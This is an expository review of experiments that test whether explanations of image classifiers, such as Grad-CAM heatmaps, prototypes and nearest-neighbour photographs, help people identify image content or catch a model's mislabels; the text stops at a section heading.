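# Evaluating AI explanations by how well they help people identify image content or detect model errors

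## What it means to judge an explanation by its use to people

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lorikeet" or "tiger cat". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from large sets of labelled photographs. Those rules are spread over millions of numerical weights that people can't simply read, so researchers have developed methods for explaining individual outputs. An explanation here is anything shown to a person to account for what the model did with an image, such as a heatmap over the picture, a few similar pictures, matched parts, or text.

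People might want an AI explanation to help them identify what an image shows, such as which of two hundred bird species is in a photograph, or to help them catch the model's mistakes so they know when to overrule it. Experiments on either use give participants a task with right and wrong answers and compare how well they do with and without the explanation.

### The classifier's output

For every class on its list the network computes a score, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write the rule as

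$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c \in C} S_c(x)$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$. A further step, the softmax function, usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for the winning class is the confidence score. It can be high when the label is wrong: for their experiments Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, picked out photographs that ResNet-34, a common network of the time, had mislabelled with a confidence of 0.8 or more. Still, the score costs nothing to display, so an explanation has to add something to it.

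Three image collections come up often. ImageNet holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from animals to household objects. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB, has photographs of 200 bird species. Most people can recognise everyday objects unaided, but few can tell similar breeds or species apart. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested lay participants on birds so that they would have to rely on the explanation instead of what they already knew.

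### The explanations that recur

Most of the methods produce a saliency map, or heatmap, which scores each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. The simplest is the gradient map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented as an image-specific class saliency map. It measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, $M_c(x) = \partial S_c(x)/\partial x$. Gradient maps look speckled, possibly because of meaningless local fluctuations in the derivative. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

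Grad-CAM, the method that the human studies test most often, works at the level of regions. A convolutional network passes the picture through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Roughly speaking, each grid records where in the picture some pattern turned up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn the last convolutional layer into a heatmap as follows:

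1. Choose the class to explain and take its score $y^c$, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in the layer.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map. This gives one weight per map, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$, which estimates how much that pattern counts towards the class.
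4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results together, and set negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the picture and lay it on top.

The result is a coarse grid. It had 14 × 14 cells in the 2016 work, which used the VGG-16 network, and *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) gives 7 × 7 for ResNet networks. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the averaging in step 3 because it treats a pattern as equally relevant everywhere in the picture, which dilutes the signal from something small, such as a lesion in a medical scan.

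Other heatmaps are made by altering the image. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. Extremal Perturbation searches for the set of pixels of a given size that keeps the score highest.

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows training images instead of a heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants the three training images of the predicted class whose internal representations in the network were closest to the input's. If the network mislabels another bird as a lorikeet, the person sees that bird beside three real lorikeets.

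Prototype explanations make a similar comparison part by part. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network that learns ten prototypes for each bird species, each a patch from a training photograph. It finds the region of a new image most similar to each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarity scores to choose a label. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. ProtoPNet uses these scores to calculate the label, whereas Grad-CAM and nearest neighbours are added to a network after it has been trained.

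### Usefulness, agreement and faithfulness

Suppose a network labels a photograph "airliner" and the heatmap highlights the sky. This is plausible because, as Lu and colleagues note, aeroplane photographs usually have sky behind the aircraft, which makes the background a statistically useful clue. The heatmap would count as a miss if scored against a box an annotator had drawn around the aircraft, but it is accurate if the network really did rely on the sky. Its value to a person depends on the task. Someone trying to guess the object from the highlighted region would see only a patch of blue, while someone deciding whether to use the network on aircraft inside a hangar would learn that it may rely on a background that is missing there.

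Usefulness is the measured change in people's performance on a task when they are given the explanation. Measuring it requires participants and a comparison group that does the same task without the explanation. Better studies add a control explanation that is random or unrelated to the model, because any highlighting might direct attention to the right place. Nguyen and colleagues used the output of a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a generic map of eye-catching regions. Such tests need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one of their scenarios at about $50.

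Agreement with annotation is the overlap between the explanation and the region that human annotators marked as relevant. The annotators are needed only once, and a computer can then score any number of methods against the same boxes, either by overlap or by the "pointing game", which checks whether the hottest point falls inside the box. However, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues observe that the annotations mark where the target is, and the evidence a network relies on may lie elsewhere.

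*There is More to Attention* (2025) compares heatmaps with records of where people looked in each image, and argues that this comparison should take precedence over other criteria because the maps are meant for human readers. The argument has some merit, since people can't use a heatmap they can't read. But a map that always outlined the bird in a photo, whether or not the network had named it correctly, could score very well and would give no warning of an error.

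Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Testing it requires only the model. One common test deletes pixels in the order of importance that the heatmap assigns and tracks how quickly the class probability falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports this test on 200 test images. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the probability curve of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, and a smaller area means a faster fall. Another check, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and if the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

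These tests have weaknesses, since an image with many deleted pixels is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the result can depend on what fills the holes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not help anyone. A complete list of a network's weights, as Colin and colleagues note, is an entirely faithful account of the network, but no user could understand it.

Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresents what the model did. The example is extreme, and a system that could tell right outputs from wrong ones so reliably could simply warn users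 about the wrong ones. But the broader claim still holds that any correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. A good result with participants therefore supports using the explanation for that task, but is weak evidence about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

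### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is the source of the usual terms for classifying these evaluations. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users doing their real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanation with those that humans produce for one another. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the job but keeps its essence, so that researchers can use lay participants, in larger numbers and at lower cost. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants and relies on a formal proxy for quality, such as agreement with annotation or a faithfulness score. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

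Human-grounded work has three possible tasks, among others. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the explanation and the output, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Unlike the two simulation tasks, the forced choice collects an opinion and has no answer key. Many image studies instead use an accept-or-reject task, in which participants see the model's label and say whether it is correct.

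Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested how safely a simplified task can stand in for a real one. Both tasks used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the simplified task, called forward simulation, 183 participants predicted whether the AI would judge a plate to be above a given fat content. In the real task, 102 participants made that judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation to help. The explanations were either four similar plates, much like a nearest-neighbour explanation, or a list of the ingredients that the AI had supposedly recognised.

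In the simulation task, participants were 64% accurate with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the similar plates. In the real task, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% of the time with the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the simulation task takes more effort, since people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making a decision. This was a single study with an invented AI, though a replication by the same team gave the same main results. At the least, success in a simulation task needs confirming in the setting where people will use the explanation.

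### Why satisfaction and trust are different measurements

The meal experiment also shows why people's opinions of an explanation are a poor measure of its usefulness. Participants in the real task trusted the ingredient lists more, but they missed more errors when using them.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings distinguish informative explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits. During practice, one group received explanations with useful information about the answer, one received "placebic" explanations that restated what was already on the screen, and one received none. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. In the test that followed, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group, which did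 no better than the group given no explanation. The task did not involve images, but satisfaction questionnaires probably have the same weakness when used to evaluate explanations of image models.

Visual explanations may even make people worse at judging when to trust a model. *Graphionale* (2026) compared a language model's reasoning drawn as a graph with the same kind of reasoning in text. On visual puzzles, participants found the graphs more satisfying and helpful, but their trust became less well matched to whether the model was right. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced over-trust, but participants liked them less.

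Trust is especially hard to score because more trust is better only when the model is right. An explanation that raises trust in every output will lead people to accept more wrong ones, which is called over-reliance. In the original Grad-CAM study, for example, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and asked which seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Grad-CAM's detailed variant and by 1.00 with an older method. This test is better than a satisfaction score because one network really was more accurate. But both networks had labelled every test image correctly, so the ratings don't show whether the workers would have noticed a mistake.

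Self-report is still common. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could identify just 128 (0.7%) that had tested their explanations on people. Their keyword search surely missed some, but they point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%. Many of the 128 simply asked participants whether something was explainable, or which of two explanations was more so. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust in it, but neither rating measures whether the students could tell a right label from a wrong one.

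Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of preference and trust may predict whether people will look at an explanation at all, and an explanation that everyone ignores cannot help. They recommend collecting these ratings alongside measures of performance, but never in place of them.

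## Identifying what an image shows with an explanation's help

One way to test a saliency map on people is to hide the parts of the picture that it does not mark as important. In the reveal design, researchers rank the pixels by their importance in the map, then uncover them from most to least important until a person can name what the picture shows. The fewer pixels people need, the better the map scores.

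### From an online game to a test of heatmaps

The design comes from a two-player game that von Ahn, Liu and Blum described in *Peekaboom* (2006). One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word that goes with it, such as "cow". The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each click by Boom uncovers a circle with a 20-pixel radius, and both players earn points when Peek types the word. Boom therefore has a reason to uncover only what Peek needs, and typically starts with the most telling part, for example by uncovering a dog's face before its legs.

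The game was meant to collect training data for computer vision programs, which at the time had trouble finding even simple objects. In its first month, 14,153 people played it and completed more than a million rounds. Boxes calculated from Boom's clicks overlapped the boxes that volunteers drew around the same objects by 0.754 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. So people who want to make a picture recognisable mostly uncover the object itself. A heatmap used in Boom's place will also do well if it uncovers the object, even if the network relied on something else.

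In 2021 Lu and colleagues put heatmaps in Boom's place. They used 300 photographs of 30 dishes from a collection called Food101, and 950 photographs of 95 kinds of animal, a set they named Animal95. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. For every photograph they ranked the pixels in five ways. One ranking was random, as a control. The others came from Grad-CAM, the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that drops negative signals on the way back through the network and tends to pick out edges. Each trial went as follows:

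1. The worker saw the top 5% of pixels, with the rest of the picture blank, and chose from a list that held the right label, several wrong ones and "I don't know".
2. After a wrong answer or an "I don't know", more pixels appeared, in steps such as 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 75%.
3. A new picture came up once the worker chose the right label, or still did not know with the whole picture in view.

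About 3,200 crowd workers each did 20 trials for 50 US cents or 40 yen, and ten workers judged each combination of picture and ranking. A worker who guessed wrong could rule that label out at the next step, so the scores at higher exposures are probably slightly too high for all the methods.

Plotting the share of correct answers against the share of the picture in view gives an accuracy-exposure curve. Lu and colleagues summed up each curve by the area under it:

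$$\text{AUC}^k = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})\,(a_i^k + a_{i-1}^k)$$

Here $r_i$ is the exposure at step $i$, running from 0 to 1, and $a_i^k$ is the accuracy at that step with method $k$. Each term is the area of one vertical strip under the curve.

In an invented example with exposures of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 1, accuracy with a good map might be 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The strips then have areas of 0.005, 0.0175, 0.14 and 0.665, which add up to about 0.83. With a poor map, accuracies of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 give about 0.55. Most of the area comes from the last, widest strip. The first tenth of the picture, where a good map should show its advantage, can contribute no more than 0.1, so two maps can differ only modestly in area even when people recognise the object much earlier with one of them.

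Grad-CAM came first on both sets, with an area of 0.639 for food and 0.752 for animals. Guided backpropagation came second, far behind on food (0.469) but close on animals (0.696). SmoothGrad and the plain gradient map followed, at about 0.4 for food and 0.6 for animals, and random pixels came last, at 0.334 and 0.354. Workers varied considerably in how early they recognised the dishes, which Lu and colleagues attributed to cultural differences, but this hardly affected the comparison. Grad-CAM stayed first and random pixels last even with an average of 0.3 answers per combination, which fewer than 100 workers could supply.

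### How automatic tests ranked the same maps

Lu and colleagues also ran four tests in which a classifier replaces the worker. Keep and Evaluate (KAE) is closest to the human task, because the trained network labels pictures in which only the most important pixels remain. Remove and Evaluate (ROAE) is a version of the deletion test for faithfulness, so a low score is good. Keep and Retrain (KAR) and Remove and Retrain (ROAR) apply the same cuts to the training pictures, train a new network on them and test it on intact pictures.

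Each cell below gives a method's rank on Food101 and then on Animal95.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Gradient map | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5, 5 |
| KAE | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 5, 5 |
| KAR | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| ROAR | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| ROAE | 5, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 5 |

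None of the automatic tests matched the workers' ranking. KAE came closest, with one adjacent pair swapped on each set. ROAE was furthest off, and on food it ranked the workers' favourite below random pixels. Lu and colleagues suspect that deleting many scattered pixels works like adding noise, which is a known way to fool a network. If so, ROAE gives scattered maps better scores for a reason unrelated to their content. Deleting Grad-CAM's single patch leaves the surroundings intact, from which the network may still recognise the picture.

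With only five rankings, a difference of one swap is weak evidence for preferring KAE to KAR. The comparison also treats the workers' order as correct, which makes sense only if the aim is to find maps that let people recognise what an image shows.

### Faces instead of objects

On ordinary photographs, heatmaps often do little more than show where the object is. To avoid this, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) used faces in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, because recognising an expression doesn't require finding an object. Their 62 participants, recruited online, said whether each face was angry or happy, or chose "I don't know".

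The study compared the gradient map, guided backpropagation and layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output score among its neurons layer by layer, back to the pixels. Each face was shown at ten exposures, from 5% to 60% of the pixels. The steps between exposures grew larger because people perceive changes roughly in proportion to what is already there. Each participant gave 300 answers, one for each combination of ten faces, three methods and ten exposures.

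Guided backpropagation gave the highest accuracy, followed by LRP and then the gradient map. The differences were greatest when about 15% of the pixels were visible, and people also took longest to answer at roughly that level. Between 6% and 15%, almost twice as many participants gave an answer with guided backpropagation as with the gradient map. Above 45%, everyone recognised the expression whichever method was used.

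Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same masked faces to the network, the default model from an open-source toolkit called EmoPy. This time no method was clearly best overall, though the gradient map did best at some exposures. They conclude that tests on the model alone are not representative of what helps people. The result does show that tests on people and tests on a model can give different results, but this network was a poor choice for the comparison. It labelled about 59% of the faces correctly, slightly less than it would have scored by always answering "happy", since 69 of the 114 faces were happy. A network that can barely tell the two expressions apart may not produce a clear ranking of the explanation methods.

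Biessmann and Refiano also looked at the faces the network misclassified. At low exposures, participants tended to repeat the network's mistake more often with guided backpropagation than with the other maps. They took this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to copy a model's errors. But participants saw only the masked face, not the network's answer. With two possible labels, any wrong answer on these faces matches the network's, and people using guided backpropagation gave more answers of every kind at those exposures. The trend may therefore have little to do with deference to the model.

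### Patches chosen by people and by explanation methods

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, compared patches that people had chosen with patches from heatmaps, which the earlier studies had not done. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and made four versions of each by blacking out all but the most important 5%. Two versions came from an earlier group of 25 people. For one, an eye tracker recorded where they looked while classifying the photograph, and for the other, they outlined the most relevant area. The other two versions came from applying Grad-CAM and XRAI to the same network, a ResNet-152. XRAI divides a picture into regions and ranks them by the importance of their pixels.

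In the first experiment, 24 participants read a label, saw a patch and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They made errors on 6.0% of the gaze patches, 7.1% of the drawn patches, 9.5% of the Grad-CAM patches and 13.2% of the XRAI patches. But the wrong labels were often easy to reject. Someone who could not recognize a dark rectangle as an office monitor could still tell it was not part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore paired each patch with a similar alternative, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse.

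The table gives the error rates from this harder version. The last column shows how often the right label was among the network's top five guesses, out of 365 labels, when given the object patches.

| Source of the patch | Objects: errors | Indoor scenes: errors | Landscapes: errors | Objects: network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
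| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

Which heatmap worked better depended on the picture. Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower half of a lighthouse or windmill and left the more distinctive top hidden. Indoors, it tended to highlight the dishes on a dining table, which show what kind of room it is, while XRAI highlighted chair seats, table legs and blank screens.

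In a third experiment, 32 of the same participants rated on a ten-point scale how well each patch depicted its label. The average ratings were 7.9 for gaze, 7.8 for drawings, 7.0 for Grad-CAM and 6.3 for XRAI. They followed performance closely, unlike the preferences in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. That may be because the question was about what the patch showed, and the raters had just spent half an hour trying to recognise such patches.

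People do not always choose the most helpful parts of an image. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which participants ranked 50 segments of a complex scene by relevance. The participants put the main object first and left out its surroundings. Other people then needed fewer segments to recognise the scene with a heatmap's order than with the participants' order.

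Patch size also matters. The network recognised none of the indoor scenes when it saw only 5% of the image, but with XRAI patches covering more than 30%, it ranked the right label in its top five at least 90% of the time, more often than with any other kind of patch. Müller and colleagues tested people only with 5% patches, so XRAI's poor results on indoor scenes might not hold for larger ones.

### What the reveal design rewards

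The main objection to these experiments is that a map can score well by showing the object, whether or not the network used it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this mistake as confirmation bias, in which people see the object highlighted and conclude that the network relies on it, when the network may be using different features. Conversely, if a network recognizes an airliner by the sky around it, a faithful map would highlight the sky and score badly.

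The results support the objection. In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, the patches that worked best for objects came from people who were not explaining the network. A program that ignored the classifier and outlined the main object would probably have done better than both heatmaps. The results for faces also support it. Participants could read expressions from guided backpropagation's pixels although the network could hardly tell anger from happiness, so they must have got much of their information from the outlines of the face. Lu and colleagues note earlier evidence that maps of this kind change little when random numbers replace a network's learned weights.

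Another problem is that the design compares equal numbers of pixels, which are not always equally easy to read. Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces connected patches, which Lu and colleagues suggest is why it performed best. They found the result counterintuitive, since guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad trace an object's outline more precisely. But when the experiment uses the map to choose which parts of the photograph to uncover, a patch shows a piece of the animal with its colour and texture, while the same number of scattered pixels may look like speckle.

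*XRAI* (2019), which introduced the region method, raises the opposite concern about counting pixels. Pixels along edges can carry more information than the same number in a smooth area, just as a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a small patch of its fur. Counting pixels would therefore put connected regions at a disadvantage. The paper proposes comparing maps at equal information instead of equal area, measuring the information in a partly revealed picture by how far a standard image format can compress it.

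Connectedness can't explain all of the results. Grad-CAM and XRAI both produce connected regions, yet people did much better with one or the other depending on the scene, and guided backpropagation came close to Grad-CAM on animals. Still, random scattered pixels are too weak a control to separate the effect of a patch's shape from that of its content. A better control would be a patch of the same size and shape in a random place, or the conspicuous-object control that Nguyen and colleagues used.

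Another option is to make all the maps equally coarse. *PhaseWin* (2026) does this in an automatic version of the test, where a model guesses instead of a person. It divides each picture into regions (50 for classification) and converts pixel-level maps into scores for those regions, so every method uncovers pieces of the same shapes. Using the same procedure with people would remove the advantage of patches over speckle, but a map could still score better by showing an object that the network had ignored.

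A poor score in the reveal design is therefore easier to interpret than a good one. If people cannot recognise anything in the most important fifth of a picture, the map is unlikely to help them understand what the network detected. When they recognise the object at once, the map may be a good explanation, or it may just show a recognisable part of the picture.

### Naming species with the whole picture in view

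Outside these experiments, people who have to identify a photograph can normally see all of it. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their participants would have done better with the whole picture and no explanation, so their results cannot show whether heatmaps are useful in practice. Testing that would require a task that people find hard even when they can see the whole picture.

In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), 1,200 online participants sorted photographs of wild bees into three easily confused species of the genus *Andrena*, which differ in the colour and fuzziness of the thorax and abdomen. All participants could look back at a sample photograph of each species. They labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with help from a ResNet-50 network, then ten more alone. Half of the photographs in each round were hard, meaning that the network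 had given the true species a probability below 80%.

Six groups of 200 people each received a different form of help. One group saw only the network's predicted species, and another also saw its confidence. The other four saw both, plus an explanation. Two of these groups saw image patches representing visual concepts, marked green if relevant to the prediction and red if not. The other two saw a nearest-neighbour explanation with three photographs.

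People were more accurate with the network's help than without it, but the groups that saw explanations did no better than those that saw only the prediction. Participants also didn't seem to learn from the help, since their accuracy in the last round was about the same as in the first. Chiaburu and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible reason. Participants were also paid only six cents per set of tasks, so they had little reason to study an explanation when they could accept the label.

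When the network was wrong, similar photographs made people more likely to repeat its mistake. People who saw only the prediction gave the same wrong answer as the network 47% of the time. Concept patches left this almost unchanged, at 45% and 48%, but similar photographs raised it to 63% for one method and 69% for the other. The likely reason is that the photographs showed bees the network had classified the same way, and three similar-looking bees can easily persuade a beginner that the label is right. Similar pictures have had better results in some tasks where people only accept or reject a label, so the effect may depend on the task as well as on the kind of explanation.

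### Finding a fault or an edited region

Müller and colleagues suggest that heatmaps are the wrong tool when people struggle to identify what an image shows, but may help when people don't know where to look. Highlighting the thorax does little for someone who can't tell two bees apart. A heatmap could, however, help someone find a small fault on a production line, which is easy to recognise once found.

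In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this with pictures of chocolate moulds, some of which contained a faulty bar. Participants always knew whether the AI had reported a fault, and for half of the experiment they also saw a box around the fault's supposed location. The researchers simulated the AI and placed the boxes by hand so that they could control when and how the AI was wrong.

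The boxes made people faster and reduced errors when they surrounded the real fault. But when the AI had correctly reported a fault and the box was around an intact bar, participants missed the real fault more often than with no box. Eye tracking showed that this was because they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often. Decades of research on visual cues in tasks such as luggage screening had found the same trade-off, and the most helpful cues tend to do the most harm when they are wrong.

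*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps in a real workplace. Workers at a Siemens electronics site in Switzerland had up to 35 minutes to check 200 product images for defects. All of them saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. The group with heatmaps performed better, and since both groups saw the score, the gain came from the heatmaps and not from AI advice in general. However, the AI alone caught 92.9% of the defects, so its heatmaps probably pointed to the right place most of the time. The boxes in the chocolate experiments helped under the same condition.

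*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps across many tasks. The maps more often had no effect than helped, and it was not unusual for them to make people perform worse.

Recent work on explaining images altered with AI relies heavily on participants' opinions, although highlighting seems well suited to such images because the viewer has to find a small region that looks slightly wrong. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 people examined ten manipulated images with a tool that explains why an image might be fake. Afterwards, 80% felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. The study could not measure whether they had become better at telling real images from fake ones, because all ten were manipulated. *XPlainVerse* (2026) has a larger, seven-stage human evaluation, but it too judges explanations mostly by ratings and preferences, such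 as which of two is more specific or easier to read.

People could use help telling real images from AI-edited ones. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 unaided participants correctly identified 71.6% of real images and 63.8% of images with an AI-edited region. When the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside that region, accuracy on the edited images fell to 56.2%. Some of the clues people had been using were apparently outside the edited region, and a box drawn around the region would discourage them from looking there.

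Showing people where to look may not be enough either. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) tracked the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether pictures contained AI edits, some covering 5–10% of the picture and others 25–40%. People could look straight at an edited region and still not recognise the change. A highlight might get them to look there sooner, but if the edit is plausible, they would also need to know what is wrong with it.

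## Deciding whether the model's label is right

In the accept-or-reject task, people say whether a model's label is correct. The task relies on people who can't name a species still being able to notice, at least sometimes, that a proposed name doesn't fit. An explanation that makes every label more convincing will raise people's scores on right labels and lower them on wrong ones, so a single average can hide its effect.

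Nguyen and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind in 2021, with 320 lay participants and 11 machine-learning researchers. The classifier was ResNet-34, which labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. About half of the lay participants judged its labels for ImageNet photographs in general, and the rest judged its labels only for photographs from Stanford Dogs.

### How the 2021 experiment worked

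All participants saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. One group, the confidence-only baseline, saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: a Grad-CAM heatmap, an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, a salient-object map or three nearest neighbours. Every group had at least 30 people.

The control explanation was a salient-object map, which marks the most conspicuous object in a picture. PoolNet draws this map from the picture alone, so its map of a bird is the same whether ResNet-34 has labelled the bird "lorikeet" or "airliner". If people do equally well with this map and with Grad-CAM, then they are not benefiting from Grad-CAM's information about the classifier.

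The AI-only baseline accepted a label if the confidence score reached a fixed threshold and rejected it otherwise. With the best thresholds, 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for Dogs, this rule made the right decision for 80.79% of ImageNet photographs and 81.14% of dogs. Accepting almost every label would have given 73.40% and 77.37%. The rule therefore catches some errors without human effort, and people using an explanation have to do better than it to justify the time they spend.

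Before each question, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three photographs of that class that the network had classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. Without this help, many people could not have judged a label such as "basset". But it meant that every group saw examples of the predicted class, with six photographs for the nearest-neighbour group and three for everyone else.

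Each person answered five practice questions with feedback and then 40 without. Ten of the 40 were attention checks with obvious answers. The analysis covered the other 30 and excluded anyone who missed any check on ImageNet or more than two on Dogs.

For each image set, Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 photographs that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images. An adversarial image is a photograph with small alterations that cause a network to mislabel it. These alterations changed each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, and participants did not know that any pictures had been altered.

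They also balanced the photographs by difficulty. An easy photograph had a right label with a confidence of at least 0.8, or a wrong label with a confidence below 0.3. A hard one had a right label with low confidence or a wrong label with high confidence. Medium photographs had confidence scores between 0.4 and 0.6. "Easy" and "hard" therefore describe how well the confidence score indicates whether the label is right, which may have little to do with how recognisable the object is.

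### Results on the balanced images

The table gives percentages. The "all images" columns include the adversarial pictures, while the other columns cover only the 300 unaltered photographs in each set, half of which had wrong labels.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet: all images | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: all images | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
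|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 85.62 | 60.80 | 61.71 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 89.14 | 59.38 | 60.56 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 86.67 | 60.31 | 56.67 | 79.03 | 32.48 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 83.77 | 60.42 | 61.67 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 89.28 | 63.33 | 57.20 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

On ImageNet, people did best with nearest neighbours, significantly better than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. People's average with Grad-CAM was only half a point higher than with the salient-object map, which ignores the classifier, and almost the same as with the confidence score alone. Scores for how well the heatmaps located the object were also poor predictors of how well people did with them.

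On Dogs, no explanation improved on the confidence score, and people did significantly worse with nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation. Two thirds of the labels in the full set were wrong, so a person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group did. Participants had no way of knowing this proportion, but they tended to believe the network. They accepted between 63% and 73% of the labels on unaltered dogs, although only half of those labels were right.

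With the salient-object map, people rejected more wrong labels on Dogs than with anything else, but they also accepted the fewest right ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the maps, which covered the whole dog or sometimes an irrelevant area, and so made people distrust the label. A bad enough explanation can therefore raise the number of errors people catch by making them distrust labels in general.

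The 11 researchers judged ImageNet pictures under the same procedure. The six who used nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. Lay participants had averaged 72.58% with Grad-CAM, so knowing how it works did not appear to make it more useful. This is weak evidence about experts, though, because each group had only five or six people and there was no confidence-only group.

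### Why similar photographs can expose a wrong label

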